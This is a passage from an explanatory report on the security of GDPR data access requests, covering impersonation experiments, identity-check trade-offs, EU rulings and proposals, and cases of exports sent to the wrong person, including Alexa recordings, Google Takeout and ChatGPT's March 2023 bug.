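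Gladis and colleagues found support for this in 21 interviews with data protection officers, the people who oversee an organisation's compliance with data protection law. All of them said they assume by default that an access request is genuine. An airline's officer asked for more proof only if something seemed "not quite right". The officer of a large tourism company called identity checks a "double-edged sword", because the law also forbids making access too hard. The officer of a national hostel chain was embarrassed to admit never having considered that someone might use a request to steal data.

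Some of the worst failures happened because employees tried to help. A former insurer of the second victim followed its normal procedure and posted its reply to the home address on file, which would have kept it from the attackers. But the address was out of date and the letter came back. An employee then tried to solve the problem by emailing everything to the attackers, without encryption or any proof of identity. The insurer apparently had no procedure for returned letters.

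In the second Belgian experiment, one organisation asked the requester to log in. The researchers' rules did not allow them to attempt this, so they tried to cancel the request. The organisation replied that the data was ready and offered to send it, and the researchers accepted.

### Why the success rates cannot be combined

*SoK* (2023), a review of research on data rights, reports success rates of roughly 30 to 70 per cent for requests from an email address resembling the victim's. The experiments had different designs and measured different things, so averaging their rates would not show how often an impostor succeeds.

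| Experiment | What the attacker knew at the start | Impersonated requests | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Di Martino and colleagues, 2018–19 | Name, email and home addresses, a social media profile, and which organisations held data | 41 organisations with manual handling | 15 released data |
| Pavur and Knerr, 2019 | Name, email addresses, phone numbers | 150 organisations | About a quarter of those holding data released sensitive data unchecked |
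| Bufalieri and colleagues, 2019–20 | Name and registered email address | 51 organisations that had relied on the email address | 19 released data |
| Di Martino and colleagues, 2020–21 | Name, email address, and a photo and date of birth from public sources | 40 organisations with manual handling | 17 released data |
| Gladis and colleagues, 2020–21 | Name and workplace | 718 requests in three names | Leaks described case by case |

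The percentages depend heavily on which organisations are counted. The 19 organisations that failed the test by Bufalieri and colleagues are 37 per cent of the 51 that received a false request, 9 per cent of the 212 that had supplied data earlier, and 6 per cent of the 326 in the wider study. The first Belgian result is 37 per cent of the organisations with manual handling, but 27 per cent of all 55. The Knerr result is a quarter of the organisations that held data on Knerr, but roughly one in eight of all those contacted.

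The attackers also used different methods. The Belgian team edited identity cards and argued with staff who refused their requests. Pavur and Knerr did not forge documents, and Di Martino and colleagues criticise them for classing some identity checks as weak without trying to pass them. Bufalieri and colleagues tested organisations that already looked careless, so their figure of 37 per cent would overstate the risk for websites in general. Most of the organisations in the two Belgian experiments were the same, so adding the results together would count those organisations twice.

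None of the samples represents organisations as a whole. Pavur and Knerr picked well-known names from several industries, mostly in the United States and Britain. The Belgian team chose popular sites and companies that its volunteers used. Gladis and colleagues let their attackers target whichever organisations looked promising. Many of those held no data on the victim, so dividing the number of leaks by 718 would mean little.

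In each of the experiments, a stranger with modest knowledge obtained private data from several organisations, some of which had better checks available and did not use them. A few careless organisations may be enough for a criminal interested in a particular person. But whether someone can get a particular conversation log depends only on how the provider that holds it handles the request, and an average across hotels and energy companies can't predict that.

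### Signs of real crime

All of these attackers were researchers. There is little evidence that criminals do the same. The most direct evidence comes from Di Martino and colleagues, who approached the 17 organisations that had passed their second experiment and interviewed three data protection officers.

The first officer worked for a company that received between 55 and 75 access requests a year and had seen no sign of abuse, though some requesters stopped replying when asked to prove who they were. The second company had received fewer than 15 requests since the GDPR took effect and had found nothing suspicious. The third had received between 100 and 200, and its officer described two suspicious cases. In one, somebody had repeatedly made requests using another person's email address. The other arose from a divorce, in which one former spouse used the procedure to try to get the other's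 personal information.

The divorce case is the clearer of the two. A former spouse may know the victim's date of birth, old addresses and bank, which is far more than the attackers in the researchers' experiments started with. It is unclear from the interview whether the attempt succeeded.

Two cases at one company cannot show how common such abuse is. Neither can the requesters who fell silent, since some may have been impostors and others genuine customers who found the check too much trouble. The interviews also leave out the most important cases, because the team spoke only to organisations that had passed its test. An organisation that fails usually doesn't know it has been deceived, since its records show an access request answered on time.

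After their main study, Gladis and colleagues sent a deliberately poor scan of one victim's real identity card, with most of it covered, to an officer who had earlier refused the request. The officer accepted the scan, even though it contained nothing that the attackers did not already know. The experiments give little support for the confidence of the healthcare officer the researchers interviewed, who believed that forged cards "usually" do not turn up because staff would become suspicious.

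In *Can Authoritative Governments Abuse the Right to Access?*, Lauradoux (2022) considers a government that impersonates its own citizens to request their data. A state can produce convincing identity documents or use copies it already has, so asking for a passport would not stop it. The attack is theoretical, but a dissident's conversations with a foreign AI assistant are an obvious target.

### Large companies, logins and AI assistants

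Pavur and Knerr found that Fortune 100 companies, the biggest American companies by revenue, tended to resist the attack, while the smallest organisations tended to ignore requests. Non-profits and companies with 100 to 1,000 employees accounted for about 70 per cent of the mishandled requests. Such organisations may be big enough to worry about the GDPR but too small to have staff trained to handle it.

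Big technology companies also have the advantage of delivering data through an automatic export behind a login, so an impostor has no employee to persuade. For *Needle in the Haystack*, Pöhn, Mörsdorf and Hommel (2023) made truthful requests to 27 services, including Google, Amazon and TikTok. In most cases the user had to be logged in, and about a quarter of the services added a password prompt or a confirmation email.

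OpenAI's self-service export also relies on a login, so the attackers in these experiments would probably have failed against it. But they failed against login-based systems partly because none of the researchers gave them a stolen password or an unlocked phone. The 14 automatic systems in the first Belgian experiment kept out strangers, but the experiment didn't test how they would treat someone already logged in to the account.

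A login-based system may be weakest where it helps people who cannot log in. The gaming company in Pavur and Knerr's test required customers to log in, but dropped the requirement for one who claimed to have forgotten the password. AI companies also need a way to help people who cannot log in, and OpenAI directs such people to its Privacy Portal. It is unknown whether the portal's checks would stop a well-prepared impostor.

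In recent studies of requests to technology companies, the requesters were entitled to the data, so the studies do not test impersonation. *Qualitative In-Depth Analysis of GDPR Data Subject Access Requests and Responses* (2025) examines replies from seven large services, including Google, Amazon and Microsoft. In *Smoke Screens and Scapegoats* (2024), one author tries to get his own data from Replika, a companion chatbot. The 300 ChatGPT users recruited by Karnam and colleagues also asked for their own archives. Some older impersonation experiments may have included Amazon or Google, which already ran voice assistants, but the researchers did not name the organisations they tested.

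Smaller companies that offer companion or therapy chatbots may be a greater concern than OpenAI or Google. They may hold conversations just as intimate as ChatGPT's, and if they answer access requests by hand and with few staff, they resemble the organisations that did worst in these tests. It would not be hard to test fairly whether a chatbot company checks identity. In the design used by Gladis and colleagues, a volunteer sends the request and receives the reply, so no one's conversations would be exposed to an outsider.

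## Checking identity and refusing requests

A provider that receives an access request can mistakenly release the data to an impostor or refuse the person the data concerns. A stricter identity check usually makes the first error less likely and the second more likely.

A provider can face the GDPR's maximum fine for giving logs to an impostor or for wrongly refusing a genuine request. As Singh and Cobbe note, regulators can also order a provider to fulfil requests or ban it from processing data, which could hurt an AI company more than a fine. A provider that discovers a leak normally has 72 hours to notify the regulator, and it must tell the victim if the risk to them is high. People harmed by either error can claim compensation.

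A user whose request is wrongly refused can complain, but a leak to an impostor usually goes unnoticed. A provider that judges its identity checks only by complaints will therefore tend to think they are too strict.

### Weighing the two errors

In this invented example, an AI company receives 100,000 access requests in a year, of which 99,900 are genuine and 100 (0.1 per cent) come from impostors. The company can use either a lax check, which accepts 24 per cent of the fraudulent requests and rejects no genuine ones, or a strict check, which accepts 2 per cent of the fraudulent requests but rejects 3 per cent of the genuine ones.

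| | Lax check | Strict check |
|---|---|---|
| Archives released to impostors | 24 | 2 |
| Genuine requesters refused | 0 | 2,997 |

The strict check prevents 22 leaks but causes 2,997 refusals, or about 136 refusals per leak prevented. It is the better choice only if one leak does more harm than 136 refusals.

That ratio depends heavily on how common fraud is. If *f* is the fraudulent share of requests, the number of refusals per leak prevented is 0.03 × (1 − *f*) ÷ (0.22 × *f*). If fraud were ten times as common, at 1 per cent of requests, the ratio would fall to 13.5, and if it were a tenth as common, the ratio would rise to more than 1,360. Nobody knows the real share for any AI company. The 24 per cent comes from Pavur and Knerr's experiment, which measured the share of organisations that failed, not the share of frauds that one company would accept.

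The harms also differ because a refused user can often try again with other proof, while nobody can take back a leaked conversation log. A ratio of 136 might be reasonable for a therapy chatbot and absurd for a supermarket loyalty card. But refusals disproportionately affect people who have lost a phone, changed their name or never had a passport, and the same people may be refused each time they ask.

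A provider can sometimes reduce both wrongful disclosures and wrongful refusals by choosing a better check instead of a stricter one. A confirmation link sent to the email address on the account takes a genuine user a few seconds to click and stops most strangers.

### The rules on identity checks

Article 12(6) of the GDPR lets a provider ask for additional information if it has reasonable doubts about who is making a request, but only for what it needs to confirm the person's identity. Under Recital 64, one of the explanatory passages that precede the GDPR's articles, a provider should use all reasonable measures to verify a requester, particularly in online services, but it should not keep personal data solely to respond to possible future requests.

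The European Data Protection Board's *Guidelines 01/2022 on data subject rights* ask providers to consider how sensitive the data are and how much harm a wrongful release could do. By that standard, a conversation log needs a stricter identity check than a newsletter subscription. The Board regards a login and password as sufficient in most cases for data inside an online account, and considers a demand for a copy of an identity document disproportionate when the requester has already logged in. If a provider has real doubts and promptly asks for more proof, the one-month deadline can pause until the requester answers.

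Whether a doubt is reasonable depends on the details of the request. Singh and Cobbe cite an example from older UK regulator guidance in which a requester writes from an email address the company knows but wants the data sent to a postal address it does not know. Asking for more proof would be prudent in that case. A company that has an ongoing relationship with the requester and sees no such warning sign should not ask for much more information than it already has.

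California sets more specific standards. Under the regulations that implement the California Consumer Privacy Act, a company can verify someone with a password-protected account through its normal login, but must make the person authenticate again before it releases data. If someone without such an account asks only which categories of data the company holds, the company must identify them to a "reasonable degree of certainty", for instance by matching two pieces of information against its records. If they ask for the data itself, the standard is a "reasonably high degree of certainty", which the company can meet by matching three pieces of information and obtaining a declaration signed under penalty of perjury.

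California also bans companies from sending certain items in reply to a request, such as Social Security numbers, driver's licence numbers, financial account numbers and passwords, however well the person has proved their identity. The company must say that it holds such an item without revealing it. This rule would have limited the damage when an education company sent Knerr's Social Security number to the simulated attacker. The rule is harder to apply to a conversation log, where the number may be in the middle of a message about a tax return.

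Requiring three matching facts gives little protection against someone close to the victim. The privacy lawyer Lindsey Tonsager identified a related problem shortly before the California law took effect. The law's definition of personal information includes information associated with a household, so a careless company might give one member's data to another.

### What defeats each check

Logging in to an account is the easiest identity check for users, because they already know how to do it. Singh and Cobbe argue that the check on an access request should be at least as strong as the service's normal login, and stronger if the data are especially revealing. According to Lauradoux, a password works only if the user has not shared it or used it elsewhere, nobody can easily guess it, and it travels over a secure connection. Google's Takeout can also require a second proof of identity. Someone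 with a stolen password or an unlocked device can still get past a simple login. Requiring a login mainly burdens people who cannot log in, such as those whose accounts the company has suspended, but who still have a right to their data.

A code or link sent to a known address stops an intruder who controls only the account, but it excludes users who have lost access to that address. The check fails if staff agree to use a new address supplied in the request, as several organisations did in the second Belgian experiment. Lauradoux explains that a contact detail the provider did not know before the request proves nothing about the requester.

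A message that asks for confirmation protects the account holder better than one that only gives notice. When Singh and Cobbe requested an archive from one social media platform, they immediately received an email warning that the account might be compromised if they did not recognise the request. The archive was ready about 19 minutes later, and they could download it without opening the email. A victim who was asleep or in a meeting would have read the warning too late. If the platform had waited for a click on a confirmation link, an intruder could not have downloaded the archive.

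In a call-back, an employee phones the number on file instead of trusting contact details in the request. A criminal can defeat this check by persuading the phone company to move the victim's number to a new SIM card. A relative who answers the victim's phone can also pass it. Recognising the user's voice no longer helps much, because software can imitate a voice from a short recording, and some assistants' archives contain hours of recordings. Call-backs take staff time and are difficult for some users, including many deaf people. An AI company may also have no phone number for the user.

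Identity checks that ask about private facts, such as a date of birth or a recent purchase, work only if an impostor doesn't know the answers. Earlier leaks, public records and replies to other access requests can contain them, and a former spouse may already know them. An AI company could ask about something less widely known, such as the subject of a recent conversation. But a user with hundreds of conversations may not remember, and a badly phrased question ("Did you ask about divorce last week?") would reveal part of the log.

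### The dispute over identity documents

Asking for a copy of a passport or identity card seems like the strictest check, and it is useful for some organisations. A bank that recorded a customer's passport details when opening the account can compare them with the copy. The requirement may also deter a casual snooper who does not want to commit forgery.

An AI company usually has nothing to compare an identity document with. A passport can show that somebody called Anna Schmidt exists, but not that she owns the account registered to a given email address. Lauradoux sets out three conditions under which checking a document works even against a very capable forger: the provider must already know the person's identity and something physical about them, such as their face; it must meet the requester in person; and its staff must know how to detect fakes. Most companies could meet the third condition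 by training their staff, but the provider of an online assistant will rarely meet the first two.

According to Timelex's *All you need to know about the right of access*, the European Data Protection Board warns that asking for copies of identity documents can endanger the security of personal data. The Board accepts the practice only if it is strictly necessary, suitable and in line with national law, and says that people should be able to black out details the provider does not need. It also recommends that the provider record that it checked the document and then delete the copy.

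Stored copies of identity documents can leak. In October 2025, the messaging platform Discord disclosed that an attack on a company handling its customer support might have exposed photos of about 70,000 users' government identity documents. The users had sent them to appeal decisions about their age, but documents collected for access requests would be just as attractive to thieves, and someone could use a stolen copy to impersonate its owner in a later request.

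Lauradoux and Santos (2022), in *Feedbacks on Guidelines 01/2022 on data subject rights*, complained that European authorities gave different recommendations about documents and asked requesters for disproportionate or unnecessary ones. They hoped the Board's guidelines would make the practice consistent.

AI has made forgery cheaper and easier, though ordinary edited scans had already fooled organisations in the Belgian experiments. In February 2024, 404 Media reported that a website called OnlyFake, which claimed to use neural networks, was selling realistic images of fake identity documents for $15. 404 Media's reporter used one to pass the identity check at OKX, a cryptocurrency exchange. Better forgery detection would do little for a provider that barely looks at the documents it receives.

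Providers could ask the requester to show an identity document and their face on a live video call. Lauradoux considers such remote checks useful only if the provider already knows the person's face. Otherwise, an impostor can show a passport with the victim's name and the impostor's own photograph, and the faces will match. The user also has to give more sensitive data to a company that may already hold too much.

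### When the impostor is a government

Lauradoux imagines an attack in which a government targeting a dissident would first work out which European services the dissident uses, or write to many of them. It would then produce genuine documents for an invented person with the dissident's name and date of birth, and give them to an agent to make the request. The agent would preferably live in the dissident's country, so that the request looked normal. A corrupt official could sell the same service to a private buyer.

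A state could target foreign visitors as well as its own citizens. Its border officials can copy visitors' passports, and it could later use the copies to request their data from companies anywhere. Commercial services that send access requests on a person's behalf would make this easier. One that Lauradoux examined could contact 1,400 organisations for a user who had uploaded a passport scan.

The government could also use the dissident's other GDPR rights. An erasure request might remove a critical blog, and a rectification request might change what its author had written. With an AI assistant, erasure could destroy a user's record of their work, though an attacker would usually gain more from obtaining the log than from deleting it.

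Lauradoux acknowledges the objection that governments have other legal ways to get data about their citizens. This objection is weaker for services abroad, which may refuse a foreign government's demands but must respond to what looks like a user's own request. The attack is still risky for the government, since some providers would alert the dissident.

Contacting the user through an address already on file would stop a government that holds only identity documents. But this conflicts with data minimisation, the principle that a provider should collect no more data than it needs. A service that lets people register without a phone number is not allowed to collect one just in case somebody later makes an access request. According to Lauradoux, making access safe seems to require some additional data. Europe's planned electronic identity systems could help EU residents, but not a dissident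 living elsewhere.

### Refusing a request as abusive

Article 12(5) allows a provider that is satisfied about the requester's identity to still refuse a "manifestly unfounded or excessive" request or charge a reasonable fee for it. The rule mainly protects providers from repetitive requests, but on 19 March 2026 the EU's highest court ruled in the Brillen Rottler case that it can also apply to a person's first request.

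A man living in Austria subscribed to the newsletter of Brillen Rottler, a family-run optician in Arnsberg, Germany, and sent it an access request thirteen days later. The optician refused because, according to reports, blog articles and lawyers' newsletters, he routinely signed up for companies' newsletters, requested his data and then demanded compensation. He said that his request was legitimate and claimed at least €1,000 for the refusal. The local court asked the Court of Justice whether a first request could be excessive and whether he could be entitled to compensation.

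According to the Court of Justice of the EU's *Judgment of the Court in Case C-526/24* (2026), a first request is abusive if its purpose was not to learn about the processing and check that it was lawful, but to create artificially the conditions for a compensation claim. Several circumstances are relevant:

- whether the person had to provide the data
- why they provided it
- how soon afterwards they made the request
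- how they behaved

A public record of many requests followed by claims can count as evidence, too.

The provider has to prove the abuse, and few requesters will have left public evidence of it as clear as what the optician described. The law firm Covington stresses that the judges set a high threshold and that "excessive" can describe the nature of a request as well as the number of requests. Arthur Cox, another law firm, points out that companies must still assess each request individually and document their evidence, so they cannot simply refuse all requests.

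The ruling also made wrongly refusing a request riskier for companies. A person can claim compensation when a company violates the right of access, and the harm can include losing control of their data or not knowing whether the company has processed it. However, the person must show that they actually suffered harm, and they get nothing if their own conduct was the determining cause of that harm. The judges left the local court in Arnsberg to apply these principles to the optician's case.

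The Brillen Rottler test does little to stop impersonation, because it concerns why someone wants the data, not who they are. The man in Austria used his own identity, and Brillen Rottler refused his request for other reasons than doubt about who he was. An impostor seeking a conversation log would probably send one polite request, claim no compensation and have no public history of making requests in the victim's name. That request would look better under the test than many genuine ones.

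The ruling is also unlikely to help an AI company refuse requests from many of its own users, because someone who has used an assistant for two years did not create the log in order to request it.

### Requests written with AI

The wording of an access request used to offer clues about who sent it. Clumsy legal language might suggest an ordinary customer, and an oddly polished letter might prompt an employee to check more closely. AI has made such clues much less useful. According to *AI-Generated Data Subject Access Requests* (Judge-Raza and Parsons, 2026), organisations now report more access requests and more complicated ones.

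On 11 November 2026, the UK's data protection regulator, the ICO, published *Subject access requests generated by artificial intelligence*. Under this guidance, using AI does not make a request invalid, and an organisation must treat it like any other. The ICO compares AI to a spelling or grammar checker. A request can cite non-existent cases or another country's laws and still be valid, as long as it is clear that the person wants their own data.

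The guidance also covers accidental leaks. An AI tool may put the wrong postal or email address in a genuine user's request, and an organisation that replies to that address will send the user's data to a stranger. The ICO says organisations should compare the address with their records and, if unsure, confirm it with the user. They remain responsible for security even when the mistake is in the request.

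The regulator also warns that criminals may use AI to create false identity documents or letters of authority, which allow a lawyer or relative to act for someone. It advises organisations that suspect a letter of authority is fake to contact the person concerned directly. This is sound advice, because a forger cannot easily intercept a call to the victim. But it only helps if an employee becomes suspicious, and a good forgery gives them no reason to be. A provider would be safer if it contacted the user whenever a third party asked for a conversation log.

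Organisations cannot easily justify delaying or refusing an AI-written request because it is long or confusing. Judge-Raza and Parsons explain that the usual one-month deadline applies, and that a long or repetitive letter is not necessarily complex enough to justify an extension. An organisation can ask what an unclear request means, which pauses the deadline, but must not use the question to pressure someone into asking for less. To refuse a request, it needs objective evidence, such as evidence of a pattern of repeated requests or an intention to harass. Long, confusing requests could still weaken security indirectly by leaving employees less time to check who sent them.

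### Proposals to narrow the right

The European Commission wants to make it easier to refuse requests. Under its Digital Omnibus, a provider could reject a request or charge a fee if a person "abuses" their GDPR rights "for purposes other than the protection of their data". The legal publisher Mondaq notes that the provider would still have to show that the request was manifestly unfounded or excessive. But a new recital would require the provider to show this only to a "reasonable level", which is meant to lower the present threshold. It is uncertain how much would change in practice.

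The proposal is not yet law. The member states agreed their negotiating position on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against it (Rudl, *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, 2026). Germany's reported objections concerned cookie rules and the lack of an impact assessment. The European Parliament should settle its own position in February 2027, and negotiations between the institutions will follow. National leaders had wanted a deal before the end of 2026 (Council of the EU, *Mandate for negotiations with the European Parliament*, 2026).

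Parliament may resist part of the change. According to MLex's *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report* (2026), a joint draft report by two parliamentary committees largely kept the safeguards for people's data rights that an earlier draft had proposed. But members have proposed many competing versions. In its *Ranking* (2026), noyb, the campaign group founded by Max Schrems, counted more than 1,000 amendments on the GDPR and the related ePrivacy rules.

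Supporters of narrowing the right of access argue that it has grown beyond its purpose and costs too much. The Commission expects its whole package, of which the access rule is a small part, to save up to €5 billion in administrative costs by 2029. DIGITALEUROPE (2022), which represents technology companies, asked the European Data Protection Board to give weight to proportionality and the freedom to conduct a business. Gerrit-Jan Zwenne, a law professor and law firm partner, argued in comments on the Board's guidelines that a requester's intention should matter because data protection is not an absolute right and has to be balanced against other rights.

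Opponents argue that people often need their data for the purposes the Commission would treat with suspicion. *Workplace Data Abuses Could Soon Be Harder to Uncover* (Turki, 2026) describes a study, commissioned by the European Trade Union Institute, that applied the proposed rules to four past workplace cases. In one, six drivers asked Uber for their data and for information about how its systems matched them with passengers, set prices and used ratings. A similar case involved Ola, an Indian ride-hailing company. In 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ordered both companies to disclose specified data and explain some of their automated decisions.

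The researchers concluded that such drivers would have had a harder time under the proposed rules, because a company could say the drivers were collecting evidence for an employment dispute. Workers might have to write narrower requests, challenge refusals or pay for legal help to get information their employer already has. The institute represents workers' interests, and nobody can be sure how a court would have decided a past case under the proposed rules. But the researchers' reasoning is plausible, because the proposal would let companies object to the purpose of a request, which they could not easily do before.

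Users of AI assistants could face the same difficulty. Someone who received dangerous medical advice from a chatbot might want the conversation log so that they can sue the company. Like the German patient who wanted his dental records, they would have a serious reason for asking other than data protection. After Brillen Rottler, companies can already refuse the most clearly abusive requests, those made to invent a reason to claim compensation, so the amendment would mainly affect less clear cases.

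In the invented example, the amendment would cause more genuine requesters to be refused and might not prevent any leaks. An impostor can claim to be worried about data protection as easily as anyone else, and may sound more convincing than an angry former employee.

A different reform would address impersonation more directly. Tonsager reported in 2019 that Pavur and Knerr had suggested lawmakers assure companies they will not be prosecuted for rejecting a suspicious request in good faith, even if it turns out to be genuine. This would ease the fear of fines that makes employees give in to impostors. It could also protect a company that simply prefers not to answer, unless the law required companies refusing on these grounds to offer the person another way to prove their identity.

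## Archives sent to the wrong person

Identity checks cannot stop a provider from sending a genuine requester someone else's data. The best-documented case involved Alexa recordings in 2018. There appears to be no confirmed case of a ChatGPT export containing another user's chats, so most evidence on misdelivery involves other kinds of data.

### The Alexa recordings

In August 2018, a German customer asked Amazon for the data it held on him. He received a 100-megabyte file two months later, according to MIT Technology Review's *A man asked for his data from Amazon* (2018). The German computer magazine c't, which broke the story, gave him the pseudonym Martin Schneider.

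*Amazon mistakenly sends couple's Alexa recordings to stranger* (Truță, 2018) quotes the magazine's description of what Schneider found. About 50 files concerned everyday matters such as Amazon searches. The rest were around 1,700 sound recordings and a PDF of transcribed Alexa commands. Schneider did not own an Alexa device. He played some of the recordings and recognised none of the voices.

Schneider emailed Amazon to report the mistake. Nobody replied, but the download link stopped working. He had already saved the files, and in mid-November he contacted c't.

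The recordings were from May 2018 and averaged about 55 a day. Most were routine commands, and the speaker had given some in the shower. *How a German Man Wanted His Amazon Data* (Dobush, 2018) reports that the alarms, Spotify requests and public transport queries revealed a good deal about his habits, job and taste in music. The journalists could also tell that he had a female companion and used Alexa to control his heating.

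The journalists identified the speaker without much difficulty. His weather queries suggested where he lived, and the first names and one surname in the recordings led them to his circle of friends. They found the rest in public information on Facebook and Twitter. When they contacted him, he was shocked and began going through everything he and his friends had asked Alexa. Vice's *Amazon sent 1,700 Alexa recordings to the wrong person* reports that the c't journalist, Holger Bleich, had permission from both men to use the data. The speaker can only have given his permission after the journalists had used the recordings to find him.

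A stranger could probably identify someone more easily from a ChatGPT archive than from an Alexa one, because the ChatGPT archive includes the user's profile details. Even without those details, the conversations would often be enough, because people usually tell ChatGPT much more about themselves than they do in short commands to Alexa.

Amazon did not answer the magazine's questions at first. It later said that an employee had made a one-time error, and it phoned both customers. It also claimed to have discovered the error itself, which Truță disputes. In a statement, Amazon called it "an unfortunate case of human error and an isolated incident" and said it had improved its processes. Dobush reports that Amazon gave the person who had been recorded a free Prime membership and two more Echo speakers.

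*Amazon reveals private Alexa voice data files*, a report by the magazine's publisher, Heise, objected that outsiders could not tell whether the incident was isolated. The objection is fair, since the public learned of this case only because Schneider recognised the mistake, kept the files and went to a journalist when Amazon ignored him. Other recipients might have deleted the files, or listened to them and told nobody.

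Amazon never explained exactly what the employee did. The speaker told c't that he had also made an access request, so someone working on both requests probably put his recordings in Schneider's archive. That archive also contained Schneider's own searches, so Amazon had not simply sent him the other man's complete archive.

MediaPost's *Bad Alexa, Notify EU Authorities That You Sent Data* repeated a claim that 3 per cent of the files contained personal data. The figure is strange because the recordings came from an identifiable man's home, so they were personal data too. The mixture of files may explain it. Fifty files out of 1,750 is about 3 per cent, so the figure probably referred to Schneider's own data.

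Heise also blamed Amazon's practice of storing Alexa recordings indefinitely. The European Data Protection Board (2021) later wrote in its guidelines on voice assistants that keeping personal data until a user asks for its deletion breaches the principle of storage limitation.

No regulator appears to have published a decision on the case. Amazon said it had contacted the authorities "on a precautionary basis". Carlo Piltz, a data protection lawyer whom c't consulted, thought the disclosure violated several GDPR provisions and said any fine was up to the authorities. Amazon's lead EU regulator, in Luxembourg, later discussed Alexa recordings with the company, according to Digital Watch's *Luxembourg's privacy authority inquires into Amazon' Alexa recordings revelations*, but those talks were about people reviewing the recordings, and the regulator had not opened a formal investigation at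 that point.

### The Google Takeout fault

When exports are automated, no employee can pick the wrong file, but a software fault can send the wrong data to many users at once. Between 21 and 25 November 2019, a fault in Google's Takeout service put some people's Google Photos videos into strangers' archives. The fault did not affect still photos or, according to Google, any other product.

Li explains in *Some Google Photos videos in 'Takeout' backups were sent to strangers* that the people whose videos leaked had been exporting their own data at the time. An affected user's archive could be missing some of their own videos, contain someone else's, or both. Google called the cause a "technical issue" and gave no further details. If the software mixed up files from exports running at the same time, that would explain both the missing and the misplaced videos, but this is an inference from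 the symptoms.

Google began emailing affected users on 4 February 2020, ten weeks after the fault ended. It apologised and advised them to delete the faulty archive and request a new one. Jon Oberheide, a co-founder of Duo Security, asked which of his videos had leaked. Google told him it could not provide a full list, according to Sophos' *Someone else may have your videos, Google tells users*. By then the videos were on other people's computers, and Google had no obvious way to get them back.

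Several news reports misstated the scale of the leak. Google told Li's site, 9to5Google, that the fault had affected less than 0.01 per cent of Photos users who attempted a Takeout export. Engadget's *Google Photos bug sent private videos to strangers* (2020) reported this as 0.01 per cent of all Photos users. The Register's *Google Takeout a bit too true to its name* applied the percentage to Photos' more than one billion users and concluded that the fault might have exposed the videos of 100,000 people or more.

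For that estimate to be right, about a billion people would have had to export their photos in five days. If, hypothetically, one million had done so, fewer than 100 would have been affected. Google did not publish the number of exports, so outsiders cannot calculate the total. Sophos made the opposite mistake by suggesting that anyone who used the service on those dates was probably affected. According to Google, fewer than one in 10,000 were.

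*Software Glitch sends Google Users' Videos to Strangers* (Paul, 2020) correctly identifies the affected users as Takeout customers and reports that Google said it told the Irish Data Protection Commission immediately. As in the Alexa case, the regulator does not seem to have published a decision.

Takeout now also delivers Gemini chats. Google says it has fixed the 2019 fault, and nothing suggests that chats have leaked in the same way. But users could have done very little to protect themselves in 2019. A stronger password or a second login step would not have helped, because everyone involved had signed in to their own account and asked for their own data.

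### Unconfirmed reports about Skype

In June 2026, a Reddit user reported receiving a stranger's data from Skype's export tool. Microsoft had closed Skype the year before but still let former users download their chat history, images, videos and files. Microsoft's *Export my Skype data* gave June 2026 as the end of the export period, after an extension the previous December.

OffSeq's *Skype data export tool returned someone else's data* (2026) reproduces the post. The user had requested an export the day before the tool was due to close. The archive was full of unfamiliar pictures and material about cryptocurrency, which the user had never been interested in. The post linked to a similar complaint from about a year earlier and mentioned others in the comments on a Dutch website.

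OffSeq, a security company, added an analysis that describes "multiple independent reports" and a possible systemic problem. The analysis is machine-generated and cites no evidence beyond the post and the complaints it mentions, so it does not corroborate them. Microsoft does not appear to have responded publicly.

At least some of what the user saw could have come from the user's own account. Skype exports include images and videos the user received, so an old account could contain years of cryptocurrency spam. A spammer might also have taken over the account and used it without the owner noticing. Neither explanation fits well if the user's own conversations were missing, as the post implies. The account names in the exported messages might settle the question, but the post does not say whose names were there. Microsoft's *How do I export or delete my Skype data?* explains how to open the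 file that contains them.

The reports therefore give Microsoft reason to investigate, but they do not establish that the tool sent anyone another person's chats. If the reports are accurate, the incidents would be the closest known parallel to a chatbot archive sent to the wrong person, because Skype exports also contain years of private written conversation.

### How ChatGPT showed users other people's data

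In the confirmed case of ChatGPT exposing users' data to others, OpenAI took the service offline on 20 March 2023 because some users could see the titles of another user's chats. The first message of a new conversation may also have been visible if both users were active at about the same time. The exposure did not involve an access request or an export.

The fault also exposed payment data, possibly that of 1.2 per cent of the ChatGPT Plus subscribers who were active during a nine-hour period, according to OpenAI's *March 20 ChatGPT outage*. A subscriber who opened the page for managing their subscription could have seen another subscriber's name, email address, payment address, card type, expiry date and the last four digits of the card number. OpenAI also sent some subscription confirmation emails, which included the card type and last four digits, to the wrong users. OpenAI believed that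 the number of people whose data someone else actually saw was extremely low.

The cause was a bug in software that OpenAI used to fetch user data from a cache, a temporary store that is faster to read than the main database. OpenAI's servers shared a set of connections to this cache. Normally a server sent a request through a connection, received the reply, and then released the connection for reuse. If the server cancelled a request after sending it but before receiving the reply, the reply stayed in the connection. The next request to use that connection could then receive the previous user's data.

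The leftover reply was usually the wrong type of data and caused an error. Occasionally it was the type the server expected, so the server treated it as valid and showed it to the wrong person. The bug became a serious problem at 1 a.m. Pacific time on 20 March, when OpenAI changed its server and accidentally caused a large increase in cancelled requests.

OpenAI fixed the bug and added checks that data from the cache belongs to the user who requested it. It also searched its logs to identify the people affected. Export software that fetches conversations through shared connections could in principle have a similar fault. The consequences for each victim would be much worse, because an archive contains whole conversations, usually hundreds of them, rather than chat titles a few words long.

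Users have reported other incidents that are harder to assess. Chase Whiteside found unfamiliar conversations in his ChatGPT history, some containing usernames and passwords. The Decoder's *ChatGPT user finds other people's private conversations and passwords in his history* covered the case while OpenAI was still investigating. OpenAI later said someone had logged in to his account from Sri Lanka, according to MSPoweruser's *ChatGPT user finds passwords of other users in conversation*, but Whiteside doubted this. If OpenAI was right, the conversations came from an intruder using his account, not from ChatGPT mixing up users' histories.

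In a post on OpenAI's community forum, *Session corruption and data leakage*, another user describes opening the Android app and finding ChatGPT halfway through a sentence in German. The user concluded that the app had connected to someone else's account, because the assistant gave a man's name, his workplace and details of emails he had drafted. The user says OpenAI did not respond to the report. Chatbots can invent such details, particularly when someone keeps asking for them, so the claim would need confirmation from the man or from OpenAI's logs.

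The forum post *ChatGPT data export ZIP downloads are incomplete/corrupted and cannot be extracted* (2026) describes a user who requested a ChatGPT archive on 8 June 2026, downloaded it three times in two browsers, and could not open any of the copies. The post does not mention anyone else's chats. A damaged archive denies the user access to their data without exposing it to anyone else.

### What would catch each mistake

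When an employee selects the wrong files, as Amazon says happened in the Alexa case, the remedy is fairly simple. Each file should carry the number of the account it came from, and software should compare that number with the requester's before the company sends the archive. A second employee could compare the numbers by hand, but people who check hundreds of correct archives tend to stop looking carefully.

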